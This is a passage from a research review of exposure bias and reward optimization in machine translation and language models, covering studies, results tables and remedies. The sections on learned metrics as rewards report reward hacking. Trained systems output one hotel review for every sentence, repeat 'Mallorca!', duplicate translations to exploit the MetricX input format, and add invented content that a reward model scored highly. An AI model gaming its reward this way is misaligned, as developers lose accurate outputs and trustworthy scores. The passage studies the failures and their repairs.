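The dispute mixes three questions: whether the mismatch exists, whether it makes output worse on text like the training data, and whether it makes output worse on unfamiliar text. The mismatch plainly exists, but the other two questions need experiments.

If a model's own prefixes cause harm, replacing them with human-written ones should improve the text that follows. *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) tested this with a Transformer trained on Wikipedia articles. The model wrote 20 tokens after prefixes of 20 to 60 tokens, which came either from real articles or from the model itself. Human-written prefixes improved automatic scores by about 1% at most, and the improvement grew little with prefix length. On a quality scale from 0 to 5, crowd workers gave an average of 3.61 after 60 human-written tokens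 and 3.59 after 60 tokens from the model.

The model could also recover from prefixes much worse than its own. Shuffling the words of a real prefix lowered BLEU by roughly 5% to 10%, but the drop shrank as the model generated more text. He et al. called this self-recovery.

Their BLEU scores compared each continuation with a large set of unrelated Wikipedia passages, so they measured whether the text looked like Wikipedia, not whether it followed from the prefix. In a second test that covered this better, the researchers treated a trained model as the true distribution, trained a smaller model on its outputs, and compared the two models' next-word probabilities. The difference was at most 3% larger after prefixes generated by the smaller model than after prefixes generated by the larger one. This is good evidence that the mismatch did little harm in that setting, though the prefixes were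 short by today's standards.

Schmidt (2019), in *Generalization in Generation*, argued on theoretical grounds that exposure bias is a failure to generalize. A large enough model trained by likelihood can match its training distribution, so the prefixes it generates look just like those in the data. He also expected the problem to matter less in translation, where the source sentence continues to guide the model. In his experiments on sentences from books, scheduled sampling lowered the average loss per test sentence only from 53.01 to 52.90. But this loss measures how well the model predicts words after correct prefixes, so it could miss an improvement in predictions after the model's own prefixes.

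*Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) provides the best evidence that errors do accumulate. It treats text generation as imitation learning, in which a learner copies an expert's decisions. If the learner's average error per step is ε in situations the expert would reach, its total error over T steps is, in theory, between Tε and T²ε. With T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the total is 1 if errors have no lasting effect and can reach 100 if each error spoils every later step.

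Arora and colleagues gave GPT-2 the first 50 tokens of Wikipedia passages and let it continue up to 512 tokens. They measured its error against a version of GPT-2 finetuned on Wikipedia. The accumulated error grew almost quadratically with length. Compared with what it would have been on correct prefixes, the error was 39% higher with ordinary sampling, 61% higher with greedy search, and 70% higher with beam search of width five.

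Several things might explain why this result differs so much from that of He and colleagues. The outputs here were several times longer. GPT-2 had not been finetuned on the Wikipedia articles, whereas their model had trained on little else, so this was arguably a test on less familiar text. The finetuned GPT-2 may also have given poor estimates of what should follow a bad prefix. Greedy search often repeated one sentence over and over, and it isn't clear what an expert should write after that.

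### Hallucination on unfamiliar text

In translation, how much the mismatch matters depends strongly on the subject matter. Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, trained a German–English system on medical texts and tested it on medical texts, IT manuals, laws, the Koran and film subtitles. They also trained a German–Romansh system on 100,000 sentence pairs from legal texts and tested it on blogs. After likelihood training, they continued with minimum risk training, using four samples per sentence and smoothed BLEU as the reward.

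| Training text | Test text | Likelihood (BLEU) | With minimum risk training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Medical | 58.9 | 58.8 |
| Medical | Average of the four other subjects | 11.2 | 12.0 |
| Legal (Romansh) | Legal | 53.9 | 53.9 |
| Legal (Romansh) | Blogs | 18.0 | 18.7 |

The extra training brought no gain on familiar subjects, though it added 0.5 BLEU in a separate test on TED talks, which were also familiar text.

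The gains on unfamiliar subjects look small in BLEU, which doesn't distinguish between types of error. The medical system often wrote fluent English unrelated to the German, which translation researchers call hallucination. For "Wir haben ihn gefunden" ("We found him"), it wrote "Do not pass it." A verse from the Koran about not listening to those who deny the truth became "Do not drive or use machines", apparently from a medicine leaflet. Native German speakers who checked the outputs found hallucinations in 33% of translations on unfamiliar subjects and 1% on medical texts. Minimum risk training lowered the rate on unfamiliar subjects to 26%. It lowered the rate from 35% to 29% for a system trained without label smoothing, a technique that keeps models from becoming too confident.

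Wang and Sennrich then looked for signs that the model relied too much on its own prefix. They measured the probability it gave to each token of the correct translation and to each token of an unrelated sentence from the medical test set. On unfamiliar subjects, the correct translation was clearly more probable only for the first few tokens. After that, the unrelated sentence was about as probable, so once the model had begun a wrong translation, the source sentence did little to correct it. Minimum risk training widened the gap between the two probabilities at later tokens.

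These results contradict Schmidt's expectation that the source sentence would make exposure bias less important. The source sentence helps only if the model uses it, and on unfamiliar text, continuing the prefix may be easier than translating the source.

### Wide beams

The same token probabilities help explain why a wider beam can make translations worse. Suppose the model gives each of the first two words of a correct translation a probability of 0.3 and each of the next twenty a probability of 0.5. The first two words of a hallucination have a probability of only 0.05 each, but the next twenty have a probability of 0.6 each because they form a stock phrase. After two words, the hallucination is 36 times less probable than the correct translation, so a narrow beam drops it. A wide beam may keep it, and after all 22 words it is about 6% more probable.

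The table shows what happened on unfamiliar subjects with the label-smoothed medical system.

| Beam width | Likelihood: BLEU | Likelihood: hallucinations | Minimum risk: BLEU | Minimum risk: hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.6 | 27% | 11.3 | 24% |
| 4 | 11.2 | 33% | 12.0 | 26% |
| 50 | 9.4 | 39% | 10.9 | 32% |

Widening the beam from 1 to 4 raised both BLEU and the number of hallucinations, so a developer who looked only at BLEU would have chosen the setting that misleads readers more often. Minimum risk training reduced the damage from wide beams but did not remove it. The annotators checked only 200 translations per system at widths 1 and 50, so the smaller differences in those rows could be due to chance. Hallucination causes only part of the damage, since wide beams also find translations that are too short, as in Stahlberg's test.

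### Source and prefix

Wang and Sennrich inferred over-reliance on the prefix from token probabilities. Voita, Sennrich and Titov measured it more directly in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (2020). Their method traces the model's score for its top token back through the network layer by layer, dividing it among the input tokens. The shares of the source and the prefix add up to one.

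They gave English–French systems prefixes taken from unrelated French sentences. The source's share dropped sharply, even when the prefix was a single token. So a translation model given a bad prefix may not recover on its own the way He and colleagues' language model did. Their model had no source sentence to stay faithful to, so it could recover by writing any sensible text.

The source's share, however, was higher when the prefixes were the model's own translations than when they were human translations. Voita and colleagues suggest that this is because the model's translations are simpler and follow the source more closely. This fits the small effects on familiar text, because a model's own prefixes cause trouble only if they contain serious mistakes. The source's share also rose as the training set grew from 1 million to 30 million sentence pairs, which suggests that systems trained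 on little data are more at risk.

Minimum risk training raised the source's share, and so did target-side word dropout, which replaced 10% of the words in the prefixes with random ones. Word dropout uses neither a reward nor the model's own outputs, so at least part of the benefit comes from training on imperfect prefixes.

### Own outputs or the reward?

Minimum risk training exposes a model to its own outputs and rewards those that score well. Wang and Sennrich did not test these two changes separately, so their experiment can't show which one reduced the hallucinations.

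A case from medical translation suggests that the reward can matter by itself. Saunders and Byrne (2020), in *Addressing Exposure Bias With Document Minimum Risk Training*, trained on English and German abstracts in which the English often had a title in square brackets that the German lacked. The likelihood-trained system learned to leave these titles out. Given one to translate into German, it wrote only "Zusammenfassung" ("abstract"). After minimum risk training, it translated the title. BLEU on the official English–German test rose only from 32.9 to 33.2.

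Saunders and Byrne call this exposure bias, but they use the term more broadly than Ranzato and colleagues did. The system went wrong at its first word, before it had generated any prefix. The mistake came from the training data, and sampling and scoring whole translations helped correct it.

Training on a model's own outputs has had mixed results. In translation, scheduled sampling achieved most of MIXER's gain without a reward, but self-training did not help Kiegeland and Kreutzer's systems. The difference is that scheduled sampling still trains the model to follow its own words with words from a human translation, though sometimes in the wrong place, whereas self-training only trains it to repeat what it wrote. Training on a model's own outputs therefore seems to help only if something else, such as a reward or a better model, indicates what it should have written.

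### Long reasoning and agents

Language models now write thousands of tokens when reasoning, and agents take many actions in a row, so the argument that errors compound has returned. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) first uses it to show that a seemingly small gain in accuracy per step makes much longer tasks possible. If each step succeeds independently with probability p and the model never corrects itself, it has an even chance of finishing ln(0.5) / ln(p) steps without an error. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 steps at 99.9%.

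They then tested whether accuracy stays constant. The model received a list of words with a number for each. In each turn it had to look up one word and add its number to a running total, without writing out any reasoning. The larger models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, got through 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time. Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on, even though a turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to a total that was already wrong.

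To find the cause, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level, which they attribute to the length of the context. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more errors, and this effect was no smaller in larger models.

This resembles exposure bias, but the mechanism may be different. The model may have learned from its training text that a record full of errors usually continues with more errors, so it could produce more of them even if the earlier mistakes are familiar. Larger models could be better at picking up such patterns, which would explain why size didn't help.

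Models that reason before answering were not affected by earlier mistakes in this test. When asked to do many additions in a single turn, GPT-5 managed more than 2,100 steps and DeepSeek-R1 more than 100, while DeepSeek-V3 without written reasoning failed at four steps. Reward training on their own outputs may have taught the reasoning models to recover from mistakes, but they can also recalculate before answering, and the comparison doesn't separate these two explanations.

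Recovery also depends on whether a model notices its mistakes. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. Averaged over 14 models without reasoning training, the success rate was 64.5% lower when the error was in the model's own answer. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of this gap. Tsui traced the problem to finetuning data. A typical answer in that data contains no expression such as "wait" or "however", while typical answers in two large collections of reasoning data contain dozens. Finetuning on 5,306 examples of corrected errors, without any reward, reduced the gap by 76%.

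Inserted errors probably make this look more important than it is. When Tsui put models' own uncorrected mistakes in a user's message instead, the models caught only 4% to 11% of them. They may not have known the right answer to most of the others.

*From Architecture to Output* (2026) examines factual errors in longer answers by one reasoning model and two conventional ones. None of 111 answers corrected the initial wrong fact. Replacing that fact and letting the model continue lowered the share of answers with later errors from 92.5% to 48.1%. But a false replacement lowered it about as much as a true one, so the models may have been elaborating on whatever fact was already there, and some facts may have led to fewer mistakes than others.

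*Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov and Dong, 2025) rejects the simple compounding formula because only about 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context. If 50 tokens in a 1,000-token answer are critical and each has a 1% chance of being wrong, 61% of answers contain no critical error. But this assumes an average of half an error per answer, whereas a 1% error rate across all 1,000 tokens would give ten. If the model still makes ten errors and all of them fall on the 50 critical tokens, each of those tokens has a 20% chance of being wrong, and almost no answer is free of errors. The chance of a correct answer therefore depends on how many important decisions it contains and how reliable each one is. For agents, it also matters whether a mistake can be undone, since a model can revise its reasoning but can't take back an email it has sent.

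### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation repairs the main flaw of scheduled sampling. In ordinary distillation, a smaller model, the student, learns by maximizing the likelihood of text generated by a stronger model, the teacher. In on-policy distillation, the student generates the text, and the teacher provides its own next-token probabilities after each prefix, as *OPRD* (2026) sets out formally. Training usually minimizes the reverse KL divergence, which Huszár had considered impractical. It is practical here because the teacher can compute the probability of any sentence, whereas the true distribution of human language is unknown.

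Suppose the student has written "the committee rejected" and, for the next word, gives "the" a probability of 0.6 and "not" 0.4. Scheduled sampling would push the student toward "not", because the reference begins "the committee did not". A teacher given the actual prefix might assign 0.95 to "the" and 0.05 to "not". The log ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's is +0.46 for "the" and −2.08 for "not", so training moves the student toward "the".

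These numbers work like rewards. *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that the gradient has the form of a policy gradient, in which the student gets a higher reward for outputs that are more probable under the teacher. On-policy distillation therefore uses a kind of reward, but it doesn't need a score for the finished answer. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) uses it to restore the reasoning of heavily compressed models. The paper emphasizes that the teacher gives feedback on every token, while a reward at the end doesn't show the student which tokens mattered.

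The teacher can also face a mismatch. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) studied a 4-billion-parameter student already trained on its teachers' reasoning. The student had trouble reproducing the teachers' steps and generally diverged more from them as the reasoning got longer. But the teacher's predictions also shifted when it continued the student's text, and this shift grew with length too. The teacher's predictions may therefore be least reliable where the student has diverged most. Another variant uses the same model as teacher and student and shows only the teacher a worked solution. *CV-OPD* (2026) cites evidence that this can leak the answer into the training signal.

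It is also unclear how often on-policy training is necessary. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) reports that well-tuned training on the teachers' outputs recovered their abilities about as well as on-policy distillation did. It also cites earlier work in which ordinary finetuning was enough when teacher and student came from the same base model. Such a teacher probably writes text much like the student's own, so the student meets few unfamiliar prefixes. In translation, too, the mismatch did little harm on familiar text.

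## Learned quality metrics as rewards

Most of the translation experiments described so far used BLEU as the reward, which may partly explain their small gains. BLEU gives a fair paraphrase a low score and subtracts little for a missing "not". Learned metrics are much more accurate on ordinary translations, and by 2021 researchers had begun to use them as rewards. Scores on these metrics rose much more than BLEU had, in some cases because the system was producing text that no longer translated the source.

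### How the metrics learn from ratings

Every year, the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has people rate the output of competing systems, and these ratings became the training data for learned metrics. From 2017, the usual method was direct assessment, in which an annotator scores each translation from 0 to 100. COMET, as described in *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (Zouhar, Chen and colleagues, 2024), adds a final layer to XLM-R, a pretrained multilingual language model, so that it outputs a single number. It takes the source sentence, the translation and the reference as input and is trained to predict the human rating. CometKiwi, the quality-estimation version, works without the reference.

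BLEURT starts from BERT, a pretrained model, and takes only the translation and the reference as input. Human ratings are scarce, so its developers first trained it on synthetic sentence pairs to predict BLEU and other automatic scores. They then trained it on human ratings from WMT, as Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021) explain in *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*.

Some related metrics use a pretrained model but no ratings. BERTScore compares the model's internal representations of the words in the translation and the reference. BARTScore uses the probability that a text-generating model assigns to the translation.

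A pretrained model represents words with similar meanings in similar ways, so "the panel rejected the budget" can score well against "the committee did not approve the budget" even though they share few words. The metric can learn from human ratings that a missing "not" bothers people more than a missing "the".

This advantage has limits even on ordinary output. Shu and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis of the 2019 WMT evaluation by Nitika Mathur and colleagues. When they looked at only the few best systems, the correlation with human judgments fell to zero or below for almost every automatic metric. Metrics based on pretrained models still did better than BLEU in almost all situations.

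### Outputs that nobody rated

Learned metrics are trained on human ratings of real systems' translations, so their training data contains few empty lines or translations into the wrong language. Zouhar and colleagues tested COMET on both kinds of output for English-to-Russian translation.

| Output | Average COMET score |
|---|---|
| Russian translation | 0.853 |
| Ukrainian translation | 0.797 |
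| Chinese translation | 0.536 |
| Unrelated Russian sentence | 0.463 |
| Empty line | 0.316 |

Under the rating guidelines, an empty line should get 0 because it preserves none of the meaning. But CometKiwi scored an empty line higher than the real English translation for eight of 550 German sentences, and the empty line's score varied with the source sentence.

COMET's scores also reflect the distribution of its training ratings. When Zouhar and colleagues removed the lowest quarter of the English–Chinese ratings and retrained COMET, the average score for the same set of test translations rose from 0.770 to 0.789. When they removed the highest quarter, the average fell to 0.751.

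These flaws do limited harm in an ordinary evaluation, since a working system rarely returns an empty line or the wrong language. Zouhar and colleagues recommend setting the score to zero for such outputs and computing an overlap score such as BLEU as a further check. The flaws are more dangerous in a reward, because training raises the probability of any output that scores well, even one the original system almost never produced.

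### One hotel review for every sentence

In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) used each of six metrics in turn as the reward. They first trained Transformers by likelihood to translate between English and each of German, Chinese and Finnish, in both directions. They then continued with minimum risk training, using 12 beam-search candidates per sentence. From each run they kept the version of the model that scored highest on the training metric and checked how its scores on the other metrics had changed. The table gives relative changes for English–German. A drop of more than 100% means a positive score became negative.

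| Reward | Change in the reward itself | BLEU | BLEURT | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| BERTScore | +0.7% | +0.7% | +0.7% | +4.6% |
| BARTScore | +92% | −100% | −80% | −574% |
| BLEURT | +15% | −100% | +15% | −435% |
| COMET | +13% | −15% | +2% | +13% |
| UniTE, without the source | +19% | −32% | −0.4% | +3% |

UniTE is a metric that, like COMET, starts from XLM-R and learns from human ratings.

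During the BLEURT run, the system's BLEU score fell from 28.4 to zero. For 689 of the 3,003 test sentences, the system wrote the same German hotel review, which praises the location and the staff and contains the nonexistent word "hilfehilfsbereit" (roughly "helphelpful"). For another 386 sentences, it wrote the same review with one letter capitalized. BLEURT gave this review 0.87 when the reference was "123", 0.90 when it was "a", and 0.83 when it was "May the sunshine always be with you." Yan and colleagues call such outputs universal translations because they score well against any reference.

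They also used entropy to measure how varied the outputs were. The reference translations had an entropy of 11.55 bits, which is the value for 3,003 different sentences. The BLEURT-trained system's outputs had an entropy of 6.58 bits, about the same as for 96 different sentences used equally often.

BARTScore had universal translations too. When the researchers trained a German–English system on it, the most frequent output was "Mallorca!" repeated many times.

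On English–German, COMET peaked after 550 steps of reward training and BERTScore after 100, but BLEURT kept rising for 5,750. That long rise hinted that something was wrong, because a system that is really translating better soon runs out of easy improvements. A system that has found a universal translation can keep raising its score by using it for more and more sentences.

Whether training on BLEURT failed depended on the target language. It also caused a collapse on English–Chinese, but it raised COMET and UniTE scores as well on all three tasks with English as the target.

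### Causes and repairs

Yan and colleagues suggest that an uneven distribution of training texts is one cause of the failure. The English–German training data contains many hotel reviews with sentences like "The room was clean and comfortable", so the translation system could easily produce similar ones. BLEURT's training data comes partly from the same sources, and the researchers suspect that its synthetic examples amplified the bias. The reviews explain the translation system's part in the failure better than BLEURT's, because Yan and colleagues did not retrain BLEURT without them.

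The other cause is how a metric computes its score. BARTScore rewards text that is probable under a language model, and repetition is very probable. After ten repetitions of "Mallorca!", an eleventh is almost certain. The researchers also tried a reversed version that measures how probable the reference is given the translation. Training with it led to universal suffixes, strings that the system could add to a correct translation without lowering the translation's score.

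Both of their fixes tie the system more closely to the words of the reference. The first mixes the reward objective with likelihood training. With 40% to 60% of the weight on the BLEURT reward, BLEU and BERTScore stayed stable and the learned metrics rose. Stopping the run trained only on BLEURT before it collapsed gave larger gains on the learned metrics, but BLEU and BERTScore fell.

The second repair is to combine two metrics. Suppose a decent translation scores 0.75 on BLEURT and 0.80 on a second metric, while the hotel review scores 0.87 and 0.10. The review scores higher on BLEURT alone, but the translation has the higher average, 0.775 to 0.485. In the experiments, combining BLEURT with either BERTScore or COMET restored the entropy of the outputs to 11.55 bits. Training on BLEURT and COMET together raised the COMET score by about 14.5%, slightly more than training on COMET alone.

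This works only when the metrics have different flaws. If the hotel review had also scored 0.87 on the second metric, the average would have favored it too, and the researchers would have had no warning from that metric. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a flaw that all their metrics share.

### When BLEU falls but translations don't get worse

A fall in BLEU is not always a sign of reward hacking, as Shu and colleagues had found earlier. They took ten beam-search candidates for each sentence and trained the system to prefer the one with the highest BLEURT score to the one with the lowest. This needs less memory than minimum risk training because the update uses only two candidates.

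| Task | BLEU before | BLEU after | BLEURT before | BLEURT after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German–English | 30.21 | 28.94 | 0.167 | 0.195 |
| Romanian–English | 34.11 | 34.17 | 0.069 | 0.077 |
| Russian–English | 34.20 | 33.07 | 0.086 | 0.155 |
| Japanese–English | 28.81 | 20.75 | 0.154 | 0.202 |

Crowd workers then compared translations from the original and BLEURT-trained systems without knowing which was which. They judged coverage (whether any meaning was missing), adequacy (whether the meaning was right) and fluency. Across the three tasks they examined, a majority of workers preferred the BLEURT-trained system's coverage in 23% of cases and the original's in 17%. Adequacy was nearly even, at 24% to 22%, and fluency was exactly even.

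This is weak evidence of improvement. With about 150 comparisons, 23% to 17% is roughly 35 wins and 26 losses, a difference that could easily arise by chance. A system trained on smoothed BLEU had a clearer lead over the original in adequacy, 26% to 16%. But the workers would certainly have noticed hotel reviews in the translations. On Japanese–English, where BLEU fell by eight points, they preferred the BLEURT-trained system's coverage in 22% of cases and the original's in 20%, though the BLEURT-trained system did slightly worse on adequacy (26% to 29%).

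Shu and colleagues also read 40 translations whose BLEURT scores had risen sharply while their BLEU scores had fallen. They considered 25 better than the original system's, 10 about equal and 5 worse. In one, "modern scientific breakthroughs" had become "the latest scientific breakthroughs", which is closer in meaning to the reference's "recent scientific achievements" but shares no more words with it.

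The two BLEURT experiments are consistent, because Shu and colleagues tested only translation into English, where BLEURT also worked for Yan and colleagues. The collapse stands out because every unrelated metric fell drastically and a few sentences made up a third of the output, so anyone who read ten translations would have seen it.

Other errors are harder to catch because they hardly affect the score. Chantal Amrhein and Rico Sennrich showed in 2022 that COMET is insensitive to wrong numbers and names, as Yan and colleagues report. They used minimum Bayes risk decoding, which generates many candidate translations and picks the one that scores highest on average when the others serve as references. This optimizes the metric without any training. If COMET barely changes when a budget of 15 million becomes 50 million, training a system on COMET does little to correct the error. BLEURT had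 a related problem with rare words. Shu and colleagues constructed two translations that differed only in a basketball player's surname, and BLEURT scored them very differently although both were about equally good.

### Training without references

Quality estimation allows training on text that nobody has translated, but without a reference the metric has less to compare the output with. *Mending the Holes* describes how several language models behaved when their only reward was MetricX, which can work with or without a reference.

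In one failure, a model with half a billion parameters learned to write its translation, then a label meaning "Chinese translation", then the same translation again. MetricX receives its input as one joined text, and some of its training inputs contained a source, a translation and a reference in that order. The repeated translation therefore sat where a reference would be and perfectly matched the first. The small model did this in 100% of cases, though larger ones did not.

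The main problem with LLaMAX3, an 8-billion-parameter multilingual model, was output in the wrong language. The researchers added two checks to the reward. A language identifier gives any output in the wrong language the lowest possible reward, −25. For other outputs, the reward is MetricX plus 20 times a word-alignment score, which uses a multilingual model's representations to measure how well the words of the source and the translation match. This score is the harmonic mean of the share of the translation's words that are aligned and the share of the source's words that are aligned.

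Suppose a source sentence and its translation each have 10 words, and 9 words in each are aligned. The aligned share is 0.9 for both sentences, so the bonus is 18. If the translation adds five unnecessary words, its share drops to 9/15, the harmonic mean to 0.72 and the bonus to 14.4. Omitting words from the translation lowers the source's share, which also reduces the bonus.

| Reward | Output in the wrong language | Average length in tokens | BLEU | xCOMET |
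|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7.7% | 83 | 15.7 | 65.7 |
| MetricX | 92.4% | 40 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| MetricX and language check | 4.0% | 79 | 12.4 | 70.8 |
| MetricX and both checks | 4.4% | 65 | 18.1 | 70.3 |

The BLEU and xCOMET scores are averages for translation from seven languages. xCOMET is another learned metric, and output in the wrong language gets an xCOMET score of zero. The reference translations averaged 62 tokens.

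The language check alone (third row) was probably not enough. It left the model with a lower BLEU score than before training. A fall in BLEU might just mean different wording, but the outputs were 17 tokens longer than the references, which suggests padding. Yet the model's xCOMET score was slightly higher than when the word-alignment score was added. A weight below 20 for the word-alignment score would also have done better on MetricX and xCOMET. The researchers chose the weight by BLEU because they consider it more reliable for languages with little data and because training on a learned metric can inflate the scores of such metrics.

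The word-alignment score can also be exploited, because a word copied from the source aligns perfectly with itself. The researchers found that this encouraged translations that mix two languages, which the ordinary language identifier often missed. They added a second program that finds and masks passages in another language before the reward is computed.

People compared the final model's translations with LLaMAX3's on two language pairs. On English–Kannada they preferred the final model's in 51% of cases and called the two equal in 39%. On Azerbaijani–Portuguese the figures were 42% and 34%. The improvement was therefore real, at least on these pairs. It didn't depend entirely on reinforcement learning. Sampling 32 translations per sentence, keeping the one with the highest combined reward and training on it by likelihood gave about 70% of the gain in BLEU but only 36% of the gain in xCOMET.

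### BLEU as a safeguard

A developer who has references can use BLEU to keep a learned metric in check. In *Translation with Thought*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO to reason briefly and then translate. When the only quality reward was a semantic metric, COMET or CometKiwi, that score stayed high while BLEU fell rapidly. They call this reward hacking and report that the model wrote vague paraphrases or copied words from the source.

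The copied source words are better evidence for this than the fall in BLEU or the vague paraphrase. They are hard to defend as a translation, and they fit the earlier finding that learned metrics can penalize output in the wrong language too lightly. The fall in BLEU would not prove it, given what Shu and colleagues found, and judging a vague paraphrase is partly a matter of taste.

Ye and colleagues remedied this by using the sum of BLEU and COMET, each on a scale from 0 to 1, as the reward. BLEU, COMET and CometKiwi then all rose during training. Training the final model on about 7,000 worked examples of reasoning brought its average across the three metrics to 62.5, and reward training then raised it to 64.8. Some of the gain from reward training was to be expected, because the reward included two of the three metrics.

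The same experiments show that repetitive output is not always a sign of hacking. Without the worked examples, three nearly identical sentences made up about 73% of the model's reasoning on Chinese–English. The most common began "I will translate this Chinese sentence into English by identifying the key phrases". The reward depended only on the final translation and the format, so this empty reasoning didn't lower it, and the model's translations still improved.

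### Rewards for individual tokens

A learned metric can also locate the errors in a translation. xCOMET marks spans of text as minor, major or critical errors. In *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings*, Ramos, Almeida and colleagues (2024) turned these marks into a reward for each token. They wanted to give the model more information than one score per sentence, not to prevent reward hacking.

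Wu and colleagues' earlier attempt to credit each word for its effect on BLEU had added almost nothing, but rewarding individual tokens with xCOMET produced a larger gain. An English–German translation model trained by likelihood had a COMET score of 87.18. Using xCOMET to reward whole sentences left the score unchanged, while using it to reward tokens raised the score to 88.27. BLEU fell slightly, from 43.07 to 42.63.

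The weights given to each kind of error mattered a good deal. The standard weights for human error annotation are 0 for a correct word and −1, −5 and −25 for minor, major and critical errors. Ramos and colleagues got better results with 8, 4, 2 and 1 for the same categories, which they attribute to the smoother steps between levels. On English–French, the standard weights left COMET at about 86.0, its level after likelihood training, and the new weights raised it to 87.2.

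Both sets of weights could cause problems with length. Under the standard weights, an empty translation gets the highest possible total because it contains no errors. Under the new ones, every extra token adds to the total, even a critical error, so adding five wrong words to ten correct ones would raise the total from 80 to 85. Ramos and colleagues say PPO's clipping keeps longer outputs from accumulating too much reward.

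On English–French, ChrF, the character-based overlap score, fell from 67.6 to 60.1 while BLEU rose by almost a point, although the two scores usually move together. The researchers suggest that the training may favor whole tokens over exact characters, but that doesn't explain why the same method hardly changed ChrF on English–German.

Two professional translators rated translations from the systems trained with token rewards and sentence rewards about equally on 200 short English–German examples, and rated both above likelihood training. Their average scores were 66.9 and 56.1 for token rewards, 66.8 and 57.6 for sentence rewards, and 64.5 and 54.2 for likelihood training. In a second test that included much longer texts, token rewards led by 2.3 points, with the clearest gains on the longest texts, where a single score gives the least information about which words were at fault. Token rewards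 are slow to compute, since xCOMET took about 400 times as long per token as BLEU.

### A reward model that was 99.5% accurate

The metrics discussed so far were general-purpose and trained on other systems' output. In *RIVAL*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) built a reward model for their own task, translating informal Chinese video subtitles into English. They followed the usual RLHF method but used a stronger model in place of human judges. For each passage, they paired a translation by GPT-4o with one by Qwen2.5-7B, the model they wanted to improve, and trained the reward model to prefer GPT-4o's.

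The reward model picked the right translation in 99.5% of pairs, which the researchers attribute to how uniform the data was. They then used it to train Qwen with GRPO. The reward rose steadily, but Qwen began to add content that was not in the source, and the reward model gave these additions high scores. According to GPT-4o's ratings, the gap between Qwen's translations and the strong translations narrowed and then widened.

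The reward model had learned to distinguish GPT-4o's translations from those of the original Qwen. It could do this by recognizing the original model's faults, without learning much about translation in general. Once training had removed those faults, the translations had new ones that the reward model had not been trained on.

To address this, Li and colleagues retrained the reward model after each round, using the current model's translations and some from earlier rounds as bad examples. The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy ratings and the CometKiwi scores.

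| Training | Accuracy | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.52 | 64.03 |
| Likelihood, on GPT-4o's translations | 2.97 | 65.89 |
| Original reward model | 2.69 | 65.22 |
| Reward model retrained once | 3.28 | 66.27 |
| Reward model retrained twice | 3.06 | 66.49 |

The method did worse than likelihood training without retraining, but better after one round of it. A second round lowered accuracy again, though CometKiwi scores kept rising. GPT-4o produced both the model translations and the ratings, so the ratings may partly reflect similarity to its own style.

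The researchers suspected that preferences alone left the model too much freedom, so in news translation they also trained the reward model to predict BLEU. On English–Chinese, the model scored 31.5 on BLEU and 65.4 on CometKiwi, the semantic metric, before training with rewards. With preferences alone, BLEU rose to 33.3 in the first round but fell to 30.1 by the third, while CometKiwi climbed to 71.9. When the reward model also predicted BLEU, BLEU reached 34.8 in the first round and 39.4 in the third, and CometKiwi ended slightly higher than with preferences alone, at 72.6. They did not test this on the subtitles, so it is unclear whether it would have stopped the invented content.

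### The same weakness in RLHF

An RLHF reward model is built much like COMET, by adding a scoring layer to a pretrained language model and training it on human judgments. Developers commonly test the reward model by its accuracy on held-out comparisons. Those comparisons use the same kind of outputs as the training data, so high accuracy is little evidence that the model will correctly score outputs that only appear after optimization.

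A reward model can score 999 of every 1,000 outputs correctly and still give its highest score to a bad one. Random tests will rarely find that output, but training will push the policy toward it once the policy samples it. BLEURT's hotel review was an extreme case of this, and *RIVAL* shows that a reward model can fail in the same way on the task it was built for.

Most RLHF reward models also work without a reference answer, so they are closer to quality estimation than to BLEURT. Developers can therefore add BLEU to the reward only where they have good reference answers, as in the BLEUBERI experiments. Simple checks on language or length carry over easily, but each catches only a flaw that somebody has already found.

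Retraining on the policy's latest outputs is the more general remedy. In translation, Li and colleagues could do this without collecting new judgments each round, because they could assume that GPT-4o's translation was better than their small model's. A developer training one of the strongest models has no better model to rely on in this way, and has to ask people to compare the new outputs.

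## Human ratings as rewards, and how far to optimize them

Learned metrics are trained on human ratings of other systems' output. Developers can also ask people to rate the output of the system they are training. Translation researchers tried this before RLHF was common, because a bilingual reader can rate a translation much faster than write one, and sites such as Facebook and eBay already let users give machine translations star ratings.

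### One rating per translation

A user normally sees and rates only one translation of a text, although a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁹⁴ possible translations that are 20 words long. The rating shows how good that translation was, but not where its mistakes are or what a better one would look like. Researchers call this bandit feedback, because a gambler choosing among slot machines ("one-armed bandits") learns only what the chosen machine pays.

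Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, tested whether a system could learn from ratings as unreliable as real human ones. They simulated the ratings by treating smoothed sentence-level BLEU as the true quality and distorting it in three ways. Rounding imitated a scale with few levels. Random noise imitated disagreement between raters, and they fitted its size to 7,200 translations that several people had rated. In that data, a translation with an average rating of 50 out of 100 could easily get individual ratings anywhere from 20 to 80. Raising the score to a power imitated harsh or generous raters. For example, a power of 4 turns a score of 0.3 into 0.008.

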